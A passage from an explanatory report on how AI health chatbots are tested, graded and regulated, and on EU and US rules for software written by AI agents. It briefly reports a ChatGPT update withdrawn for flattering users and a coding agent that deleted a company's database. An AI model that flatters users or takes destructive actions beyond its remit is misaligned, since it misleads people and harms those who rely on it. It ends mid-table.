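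All 3,000 cases must also be emergencies, because the test is counting missed emergencies. If 1% of users have an emergency, the team would need about 300,000 ordinary conversations to collect 3,000 emergencies. This is one reason to use written cases, even though they are less realistic.

A triage tool's overall error rate can be much lower than its error rate for the most urgent patients. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two AI triage tools on 10,030 records from a hospital emergency department. The better tool rated 13.1% of all patients as less urgent than they were. It did so for 67.1% of patients at the most urgent of the five levels, though nearly always by just one level.

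### Variants of one case

Researchers often make many test cases from a few by changing details. The 960 responses in the Mount Sinai test, for example, came from 60 vignettes in 16 versions each, so they are not 960 independent cases. If a model doesn't recognise a dangerous asthma attack, it will probably get most versions of that vignette wrong, whatever the patient's race or gender.

A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of variants is worth:

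effective cases = total responses ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions of each case, and r is the correlation between the results for versions of the same case. The 960 responses are equivalent to 960 independent cases if r is 0, about 113 if r is 0.5, and 60 if r is 1. Finding no failures in 960 independent cases would rule out failure rates above 0.3%, but with 113 the limit is 2.7%.

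A model's errors on two wordings of the same question can be highly correlated. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports on a model that answered 1,664 questions about patients' records and got 78 wrong. When the researchers reworded the questions, the model answered one wording correctly and the other incorrectly in only 38 cases. So it must have got at least 40 of the 78 wrong again. If errors on the two wordings were independent and equally likely, it would have repeated only about four.

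Testing variants of a case helps show which details change the answer. Running the same case repeatedly shows how consistent a tool is, but a consistent tool may repeat the same wrong answer. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times on each of two tools. The less accurate tool gave each case the same urgency level every time, while the more accurate one gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average.

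### AI models as graders

HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, because marking all 48,562 criteria by hand would take about 400 hours at 30 seconds each.

Researchers check such a grader by comparing its decisions with those of doctors. HealthBench uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criteria the answer met and criteria it didn't. In a sample of 3,000 examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against doctors, while doctors scored 0.681 against one another. By this measure the grader is about as good as another doctor, but doctors often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that doctors disagreed in 22.5% of gradings, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement,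 while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers could therefore prevent some disagreement by including more facts, but only a small part of it.

A grader can also be too strict or too lenient. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, every AI grader gave lower scores than the doctors' agreed marks. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B as the grader instead of GPT-4.1. Gemma was 6.4 points stricter on one set of criteria but more lenient on another, so no single correction makes the two graders' scores comparable. Two companies' HealthBench scores therefore can't be compared directly if they come from different graders.

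Omissions also seem harder for graders to judge. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5's grades matched doctors' grades less closely on whether an answer included required content (0.768, where 1 is perfect) than on whether it contained an error (0.920). This matters because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions.

Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score their two triage tools on a six-point scale. It gave the better tool an average of 4.54, compared with 5.75 from clinicians, and the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.19. The clinicians gave that tool close to full marks on most points, so their scores had little variation for GPT-5.2 to match. Still, GPT-5.2 and the clinicians rated the same tool higher. AI graders may therefore be good enough to choose between two versions of a product, but not to prove that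 serious failures are rare.

Narrower questions help. *RubricsTree* (2026) breaks broad criteria into yes-or-no items, which raised agreement with experts from 0.431 to 0.787 on a scale where 0 is chance. Another approach is to use several graders. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models score medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, and the median limits the effect of such habits. It doesn't remove a mistake that most of the graders share. (One of the five was also grading its own answers.)

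A sample of a given size supports a weaker conclusion when the grader misses errors. If it overlooks a fifth of the missed emergencies, finding none in 3,000 cases shows only that their rate is below about 1 in 800. Doctors can check the grader by reading every answer it flags and a random sample of the rest.

### When the model changes

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. A hospital that spent April testing the first would soon have had results for an outdated model. Strictly, if a model makes no errors in 3,000 test cases, that puts a limit on the likely error rate of only the version tested. The old results still give some confidence in a new version, which is usually at least as capable. But an update can also introduce faults, and OpenAI had to withdraw one that made ChatGPT flatter its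 users.

The quickest way to check an update is to run the same cases on the old and new versions and read the answers that changed. Suppose the old version failed 30 of 3,000 cases and the new one fails 20. The update may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15 new ones. If most of the 15 are stroke cases, the team should not release the update, even though it fails fewer cases overall.

Test cases also become less useful over time, because developers adjust a product until it passes them and published cases can end up in a model's training data. A team can limit this by keeping some cases secret and adding new ones from reported incidents. *EvidenceAgentBench* takes its questions from medical reviews published since July 2026, after the stated training cut-offs of the major commercial models.

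Changing the instructions, the search source or the software around the model can alter the answers as much as replacing the model can. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, DCB0129 requires makers to keep managing risks after product changes. A buyer can ask for notice of every update or for a fixed version, but a fixed version keeps its faults and the supplier will eventually retire it.

### Harm that nobody reports

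ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, put chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards. According to *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, the list draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and ECRI's own tests. In one test, a chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode over the patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns.

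According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI ranks hazards by how urgent it considers them, not by how often known incidents occur or how severe they are. Chatbots' first place therefore doesn't mean that they hurt the most people. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* puts wrongly connected tubes, which have killed patients, fifth. ECRI tested general chatbots and left out ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence.

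Incident reports help uncover new kinds of failure, and each report can become a test case. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. ECRI's *AI Resources* page offers a guide to reporting problems with AI-enabled devices, and the NHS has a national system for reporting patient safety events. But a member of the public who gets bad advice at home is unlikely to use either.

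Harm from chatbots is probably undercounted for other reasons too. A patient who delayed care on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, and a late diagnosis can look like bad luck. Doctors may not ask about chatbots, and patients may not mention them. The chatbot company usually doesn't know what happened to the patient, and the hospital hasn't seen the chat. If half of the people harmed saw a doctor, a fifth of those mentioned the chatbot, and a tenth of their doctors filed a report, only one case in 100 would be recorded.

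Some of the harm blamed on chatbots would have happened anyway, but there are probably too few of these reports to make up for the cases nobody reports. Hospitals could get a better count by asking every patient who arrives late with a heart attack or stroke whether they had consulted a chatbot and, if so, whether staff may read the conversation.

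## Rules for health chatbots and clinical software

A regulator can make a company test a health product before selling it and report serious harm afterwards. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, these duties apply mainly to medical devices, so the first legal question about a chatbot is whether it counts as one.

### When software becomes a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but usually not software for administrative tasks, such as billing, or for general wellness information.

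The law turns on a product's purpose and not on its technology, so companies can build both regulated and unregulated products on one model.

| Product built on the same model | Purpose | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Answering questions on any subject | Not a device |
| Booking assistant for a clinic | Scheduling | Not a device |
| Reference tool for doctors that displays its sources | Supporting a doctor's decision | Exempt if it meets four conditions |
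| App that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take | Treatment | Device |

The general chatbot may give a user the same advice about insulin as the app. OpenAI states in its terms that it does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment. This supports the view that ChatGPT is not a device but doesn't settle the matter, because FDA regulations let the agency infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design and the circumstances in which the company sells it. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advises companies to consider what their product is realistically likely to output to users, as well as what they claim for it.

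There are reasonable arguments both for and against regulating a product like ChatGPT as a medical device. OpenAI has launched a version of it for health questions, so the company should expect people to rely on the answers. But people also look up symptoms in search engines, so a rule that treated every general product as a device once enough people used it for health would cover those too.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce content such as text or images). According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledged that "some or all" of the generative AI functions now used in health care may fall outside its focus, but did not specify which.

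Many older AI products are clearly devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 of them since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through the 510(k) process, in which the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This suits software that does one fixed job, such as measuring a tumour on a scan, but is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers any question, because no close equivalent exists.

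Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any generative product. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In it, a language model talks to the patient while a fixed protocol determines what happens, under a clinician's supervision. The sources may differ only on whether such a mixture counts as generative AI. Neither describes an authorised product in which the model decides the treatment.

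### The exemption for tools that advise doctors

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. In 2016 Congress exempted some of it from device law. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
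- It makes its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot for patients fails the third condition. A tool that links each recommendation to a guideline is likely to meet the fourth, because the doctor can read the guideline. A model's explanation is a weaker basis, because it may not reflect how the model produced the recommendation.

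The fourth condition also requires only that the doctor be able to check the tool's advice, and wrong advice misled even the specially trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. The exemption therefore leaves some tools without FDA review and relies instead on a human check that often fails.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation counted as a device, while software that offered a list of options could be exempt. The revision relaxed this position for cases where only one option makes clinical sense. The American Hospital Association has asked the agency to make the change permanent.

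The old rule required a list of options, based on the idea that a doctor who sees several has to think about them. The evidence for this idea is poor, since the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice more often when it came in a list. Dropping the requirement probably reduces safety very little.

The agency updated its guidance on wellness products at the same time. AHA objects to the part that allows wellness apps that are not devices to recommend that a user contact a health care provider. Hospitals want looser rules for the tools their own doctors use and stricter rules for consumer apps. One safety argument for the difference is that doctors are better able to spot mistakes than consumers are. But an app could also do harm if it detects a worrying pulse and is not allowed to suggest seeing a doctor.

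### Chatbots for mental health

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. These range from therapy chatbots to diagnostic tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee weighs guardrails for generative AI*. Supporters hope these devices can help people who cannot get an appointment with a therapist.

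Mondaq reports that the FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for a mental health condition. Most of the few digital products authorised for mental health don't use AI, and patients need a prescription to use them alongside ordinary care. The agency acknowledged that the procedures it designed for unchanging products are hard to apply to ones that change rapidly.

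Anyone who talks to a chatbot about depression is using a product that the FDA has not authorised for that purpose. A company needs authorisation to advertise its chatbot as a treatment for depression, but may not need it to offer companionship or help with everyday stress, even if many of its users are depressed.

### How the FDA proposes to judge risk

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper contains 26 questions and imposes no requirements. The agency did not address whether existing law would allow it to adopt the ideas. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance followed only years later.

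The paper sorts each function of a product along two axes. One is how independently the function acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as telling a person to seek emergency care.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes an action on its own.

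The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe, and risk rises along both axes. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products authorised, lists some of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department or how to adjust an insulin dose ranks high. When no doctor is involved, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

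The table places three products on the axes. The first and third placements follow the FDA's examples, and the second is a judgement based on them.

| Product | How independently it acts | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that tells a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care | Step 2: it directs an action, and the patient decides | Severe: a missed heart attack can kill |
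| Tool that comments on a clinician's notes, like AI Consult in Kenya | Step 2: it directs an action, and a trained person decides | Mild to severe, depending on the patient, but the clinician may catch the mistake |
| Agent that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Step 4: it acts alone | Mild for most patients, severe for one with an allergy |

The chest pain chatbot only provides information, but it could easily do more harm than the agent that writes prescriptions, so a regulator who looked only at autonomy would examine the wrong product more closely. But the FDA has not proposed a way to weigh one axis against the other. Covington also notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

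A product's classification depends on what it does in practice. According to Hall Render, an output can direct an action even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, "People with your symptoms usually go to hospital tonight" is a recommendation, though it uses neither word. Products for patients may rank higher on the second axis because patients are less able to check an answer. The agency would also count harm from too much care as well as too little, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would not score well.

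The FDA also proposes to judge whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. The complaint in Winters' case describes this kind of drift, which testing single replies would not have detected.

### Testing competence

FDA (2026) suggests assessing generative devices in a similar way to doctors, because nobody can test every question that a user might type. Doctors pass exams, treat patients under supervision and then remain open to review, but they don't have to prove in advance that they can handle every possible patient.

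The first stage is to benchmark the finished product. Innolitics lists ten areas to test: three on safety, four on clinical skill, two on consistent performance across users and wordings, and one on agents. Many cover failures that researchers have already measured. One safety test would check whether false reassurance in a message makes the product miss an emergency, as it did in Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health. One test of clinical skill would check whether the product asks follow-up questions, which the chatbots studied by Draelos and colleagues almost never did, and another would cover dosing by weight and kidney function. The product would also have to answer consistently when a question is reworded, and an agent would have to get human approval before doing anything irreversible. Refusing too often would also count as a failure.

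The second stage is confirmation in conditions closer to real care. There are five options, in rising order of rigour and risk to patients:

- running the product on records of past patients
- running it silently alongside real care
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers on real cases
- a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial

The FDA expects that some products would not need a prospective study, but the evidence so far suggests caution about skipping one for chatbots that advise the public. In the UK trial, models did far better on their own than when real people used them. Testing with scripted actors might not reveal that gap, because the actors know which symptoms matter.

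To decide whether a product is good enough on questions with no single right answer, the agency suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A panel will think of things that a single doctor forgets, so a product could match the median clinician and still fall well short of the panel. Neither comparison shows whether the product is better than a search engine or a guess, which are the real alternatives for someone who can't afford a doctor or can't get one in the middle of the night.

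The people or language models that score the answers would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the model being tested. Under that rule, OpenAI probably could not rely on HealthBench scores for its own products, because it built the benchmark and its GPT-4.1 model grades the answers.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. This is the most disputed idea in the paper. The company could repeat its benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, or watch for gradual changes in performance. Another AI system could do some of the monitoring, but somebody would have to test that system too.

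Innolitics strongly supports accepting monitoring after release in place of evidence from before it. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model with one group of patients, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring also picks up failures that nobody predicted. These are good points, especially since developers update their models so often. Innolitics sells this kind of work and has argued for the trade since 2024. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept it.

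Monitoring a random sample of conversations can take years to find a rare error. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month about symptoms, 1% of them involve an emergency, and it misses one emergency in 500. It will then miss 20 emergencies a month. If clinicians read 1,000 random conversations a month, they will see about ten emergencies, and will find a missed one about once every 50 months, during which the chatbot will miss about 1,000.

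Reading only conversations that involve an emergency would be far more efficient. If the clinicians read 1,000 of those a month, they would find about two misses. But the company would need a system to pick out the emergencies, and that system may overlook the same ones the chatbot does. Monitoring can probably replace some of the evidence on a product that gives low-risk advice, where early mistakes do little damage. It is a poor substitute for a large test on emergencies before release.

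Many companies that sell medical products rent the underlying model from another company, which can change it at any time. The FDA suggests repeating the pre-release benchmark tests after each change and comparing the results. At present, a company can make changes without a new application if it described them in advance, but it can't do this for model updates it doesn't know about.

Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information about a model, such as its known failures and the source of its training data, in a voluntary master file. Companies that build on the model could then refer to the file in their own applications. Having a file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to prove that its own product is safe. The agency has asked what would persuade developers to take part, since they have little reason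 to disclose this information.

### Who objects, and why

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Business groups support the two axes but have reservations about how the FDA might use them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise describe similar products differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries. If a slightly more direct answer moved a product into a much stricter category, companies would design around the boundary instead of the risk. A chatbot might then say "some people seek care for this" when "go to hospital now" would be safer. The FDA could reduce this problem by making its requirements gradually stricter along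 both axes.

The Chamber also argues that a product should not count as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. In the first case, a doctor will see the patient before anything happens. But many people use chatbots because they have no appointment, so no doctor checks the answer before they act on it.

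The Chamber's third objection is to the word "competency", because a general label could suggest humanlike ability. It would rather have each product tested on the specific tasks it is meant to do, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The two approaches may not differ much, as the FDA would choose the tests for each product according to its intended use and risk. The label matters more to the public, because someone who hears that a chatbot has passed a competency assessment may trust it on questions that the assessment never covered.

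Doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who is held responsible for errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they believe developers are best equipped to evaluate them. A developer can run thousands of test cases, which a doctor with ten minutes per patient has no time to do. Still, the hospital decides how to set up the tool and who uses it, and the doctor may have information about the patient that the model lacks. England's two safety standards already divide the work between makers and the organisations that adopt their products. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for oversight based on risk.

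An earlier consultation, in 2025, drew more than 100 comments on how to monitor AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting of problems, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and companies opposed new requirements. Each group mostly asked for others to do more, which helps explain why agreement is slow. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a similar split after the committee's first meeting. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures.

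According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion between regulators. In the United States, the FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors. The FDA would therefore come close to issuing a medical licence if it assessed software the way medical boards assess doctors.

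### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British device law also depends on the purpose the maker states. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces it, has run a scheme called the AI Airlock since 2024. Makers of selected AI products work with the regulator on questions that existing rules leave open, such as how to test for fabricated answers or monitor a product that changes. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules.

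The European Union has two overlapping laws. Its Medical Device Regulation assigns software to a risk class according to the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment nearly always falls into a class that an independent body must assess. The AI Act treats a device as high-risk if it uses AI and needs such an assessment, which adds requirements on matters such as data quality, record keeping and human oversight. The Act separately lists AI systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

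The device rules, and the high-risk duties that follow from them, do not cover a general chatbot without a stated medical purpose. Europe therefore has the same gap as the United States.

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for the separately listed systems and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A month later it proposed regulating medical devices mainly under their own law, with fewer duties directly under the AI Act. Companies had complained of doing similar paperwork twice. The risk in removing the overlap is that the device rules, which legislators wrote before chatbots became common, cover problems specific to AI in less detail.

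### Licences and lawsuits

Some US states have addressed the problem through laws on who may practise medicine. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from using titles or wording that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. Illinois went further in 2025 and banned the use of AI to provide therapy, although therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling.

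The California law deals with deception. A chatbot that called itself "Dr Lee" would break it, but one that gave bad advice under its own name might not. None of the errors in the bromide case or the UK trial depended on anyone mistaking the chatbot for a doctor. The Illinois law covers the advice itself, but it also blocks a therapy chatbot that might help people who have no therapist.

A lawsuit reported in September 2026 alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems, and that this led to a crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). Winters makes a similar claim about unlicensed practice. Legislators wrote these laws with people in mind, and a court will have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question. If it does, the same reasoning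 could apply even when the advice is correct.

Even a plaintiff who wins that argument still has to prove that the advice caused the harm. This can be especially difficult in mental health cases, where the person may have been getting worse before they opened the chat.

### How much a disclaimer is worth

Companies use disclaimers such as "ChatGPT is not a doctor" partly to keep a product outside device law by denying that it has a medical purpose. The FDA's paper gives little support to this tactic. Under its approach, an answer that told the patient what to do would be just as directive with "talk to your doctor" added. Even the Chamber of Commerce accepts this.

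The other purpose is to defend the company in court, where a clear warning can help it argue that the user knew the risk. But in many US states a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Winters' lawyers can point to the design he wants the court to order, a chatbot that ends the conversation in an emergency. OpenAI could reply that no chatbot recognises every emergency and that wrongly ending conversations would also hurt people. A court may first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, since these rules do not apply to services.

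The wording and timing of a warning also matter. Warnings about specific answers seemed to help the doctors in the trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, but a warning that appears unchanged under every answer gives users no particular reason to doubt the one they are reading.

A disclaimer is also less convincing when the product contradicts it. In Winters' case, a jury could reasonably conclude that specific reassurance about his symptoms influenced him more than a general notice about possible mistakes. The more a company markets a chatbot as a place to bring health questions and medical records, the harder it is to argue that nobody should have relied on its answers.

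## Rules for software and security tools

In the United States, a company usually needs the FDA's authorisation before it sells an app that calculates insulin doses. A company generally needs no approval in the United States or Europe to sell a coding assistant or a tool that sorts security alerts. The law instead puts most duties on whoever sells or runs the finished software, and those duties differ little whether a person or a model wrote the code.

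This approach suits tools with many uses, because a regulator could test a coding assistant on a thousand tasks without learning whether one company's login page is safe. But the company responsible for a flaw may have no one who has read the code.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The Act defines the manufacturer as whoever develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even if it is free. A company that leaves all the programming to an AI agent is therefore still the manufacturer.

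Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes non-binding guidance from the European Commission on what the act covers. Under that guidance, the act covers software that users install or otherwise run themselves, but usually not software that runs remotely. It covers a phone app and any server that the app's maker developed and that the app needs in order to work, but not an ordinary shop website. Another EU law deals with the security of medium-sized and large cloud companies. The Cyber Resilience Act probably covers a coding agent that developers install, but not a chatbot that people open in a browser.

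The main duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of each product and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to track its components and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some products, such as firewalls, need an independent check (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

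These requirements concern how well a product resists attack. The act sets no standard for how accurately a tool sorts security alerts, so a tool could meet all the requirements and still close alerts about real attacks.

One duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They report through a website run by the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

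| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix is available |
| Final report on an incident | About a month after the fuller notification |

The reporting duty also covers old products, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. It doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher has reported privately and no attacker has used. But the definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, so if a coding agent deletes the database behind a company's app, the company may have to report the deletion.

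Legislators have not delayed the Cyber Resilience Act's 2027 deadline, but the technical standards that explain how to comply are arriving late. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are still in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Companies therefore have about a year to design products around standards that are mostly unfinished. Amendments in 2026 delayed the AI Act, which will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

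### One flaw under two laws

Suppose a German company with 40 staff releases a phone app for family photos in early 2028. A coding agent wrote the search function, which passes its tests but allows SQL injection. An attacker uses the flaw to delete the photos of 3,000 customers.

As the manufacturer, the company has to answer to regulators under the Cyber Resilience Act. The flaw was unknown when the app went on sale, so the company didn't break the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. But it also had a general duty to assess the risks and build the app securely. SQL injection is one of the best-known flaws in programming, so the company would have little excuse for not testing for it, even though an agent wrote the code.

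If the company learns of the attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must also fix the flaw without delay and tell affected users how to protect themselves. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above €600 million. Regulators must take a company's size into account and cannot fine a small company just for missing the 24-hour deadline.

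None of that money goes to the customers, who would rely on the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, for compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defective product even if they were careful. The old rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised directive covers software whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

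A customer has to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the company broke the Cyber Resilience Act, the defect could be easier to prove, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The company can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. If recovering the photos costs each customer €100, the company faces claims of €300,000. Under the old rules, customers had to bear the first €500 of property damage, so they would have recovered nothing.

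If the attacker in the example had copied the photos without deleting them, the customers would have no claim under the directive, because it covers the loss or corruption of data, not its exposure. They would mostly have to rely on data protection law. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that only natural persons can claim, so business customers would have to rely on their contracts. The car rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database therefore could not have used the directive even if they had been in Europe.

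### Whether the model's maker pays

The customers probably couldn't claim compensation from the coding agent's supplier. A component maker can be liable for a defective product, but the agent is a tool used to make the app, not a component of it. The app company could try to recover its losses under its contract with the supplier, but software contracts usually limit the supplier's liability.

Suppose the photo app has a built-in assistant that deletes the wrong album when a user asks it to tidy up. The directive recognises software, including AI systems, as a possible component, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, so the developer of the assistant's model could be liable too. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them.

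The table applies the two laws to four versions of the example. The entries are an interpretation of the rules, which courts have not yet tested on AI-written code.

| Source of the flaw | Who must deal with it under the Cyber Resilience Act | Whom a private customer can claim from |
|---|---|---|
| Code an agent wrote for the app | The app company | The app company |
| A free package the agent installed | The app company, which must also tell the package's maintainers | The app company |
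| A paid component from another supplier | The app company, and the supplier for its own product | Either company |
| A model built into the app | The app company, and perhaps the model's developer | The app company, and probably the model's developer |

A malicious package with an invented name would fall under the second row. Manufacturers must take due care when they add other people's components, and letting an agent install an unfamiliar package without checking it would be hard to defend as due care.

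The same row applies to curl, the free program whose developers struggled with AI-assisted reports. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. This could help volunteer maintainers if manufacturers send good fixes, but it could also give them more reports to handle. The act places few duties on organisations that support free software and none on individuals who give it away.

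### Late national laws

EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has passed its own law. Until then, an Austrian who loses photos may have to rely on Austria's 1988 act, which courts would interpret in line with the directive where they can. Austrian companies still have little reason to wait, because the directive determines most of what the national law will say, and anyone who sells in Germany is subject to the new rules there.

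### The United States

Outside certain sectors, US federal law sets no general security standard for commercial software. The government has had more influence as a buyer than as a regulator. After an executive order in 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Secure Software Development Framework. The framework has four groups of practices: preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, producing secure software, and responding to vulnerabilities. A team that follows it would review and test AI-written code as it would any other code.

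Memos from the White House budget office in 2022 and 2023 required federal agencies to obtain a signed statement, or attestation, that a supplier had followed NIST's guidance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The office cancelled that requirement on 23 January 2026. The new memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), makes each agency's head responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network. Agencies can still ask for an attestation.

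The budget office criticised the old system as "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). But Steve Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form was not especially burdensome. His group's main concern was that it covered only some of NIST's practices. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements.

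That reply weakens the complaint about cost, but it suggests that the form changed little at well-run companies. Any benefit would have come from weaker suppliers, who had to improve or sign a false statement to the government. An attestation also describes a process, so a supplier could truthfully sign one and still sell a program with an SQL injection flaw.

NIST published SP 800-218A, its supplement on generative AI, in July 2024 for companies that build models, put them into products or buy them. Its recommendations include checking training data for tampering and protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Because most of its advice is about developing AI systems securely, a developer who uses a chatbot to write a login page will get more from the original framework.

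### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Much of the advice specific to AI is voluntary:

| Guidance | What it asks for | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
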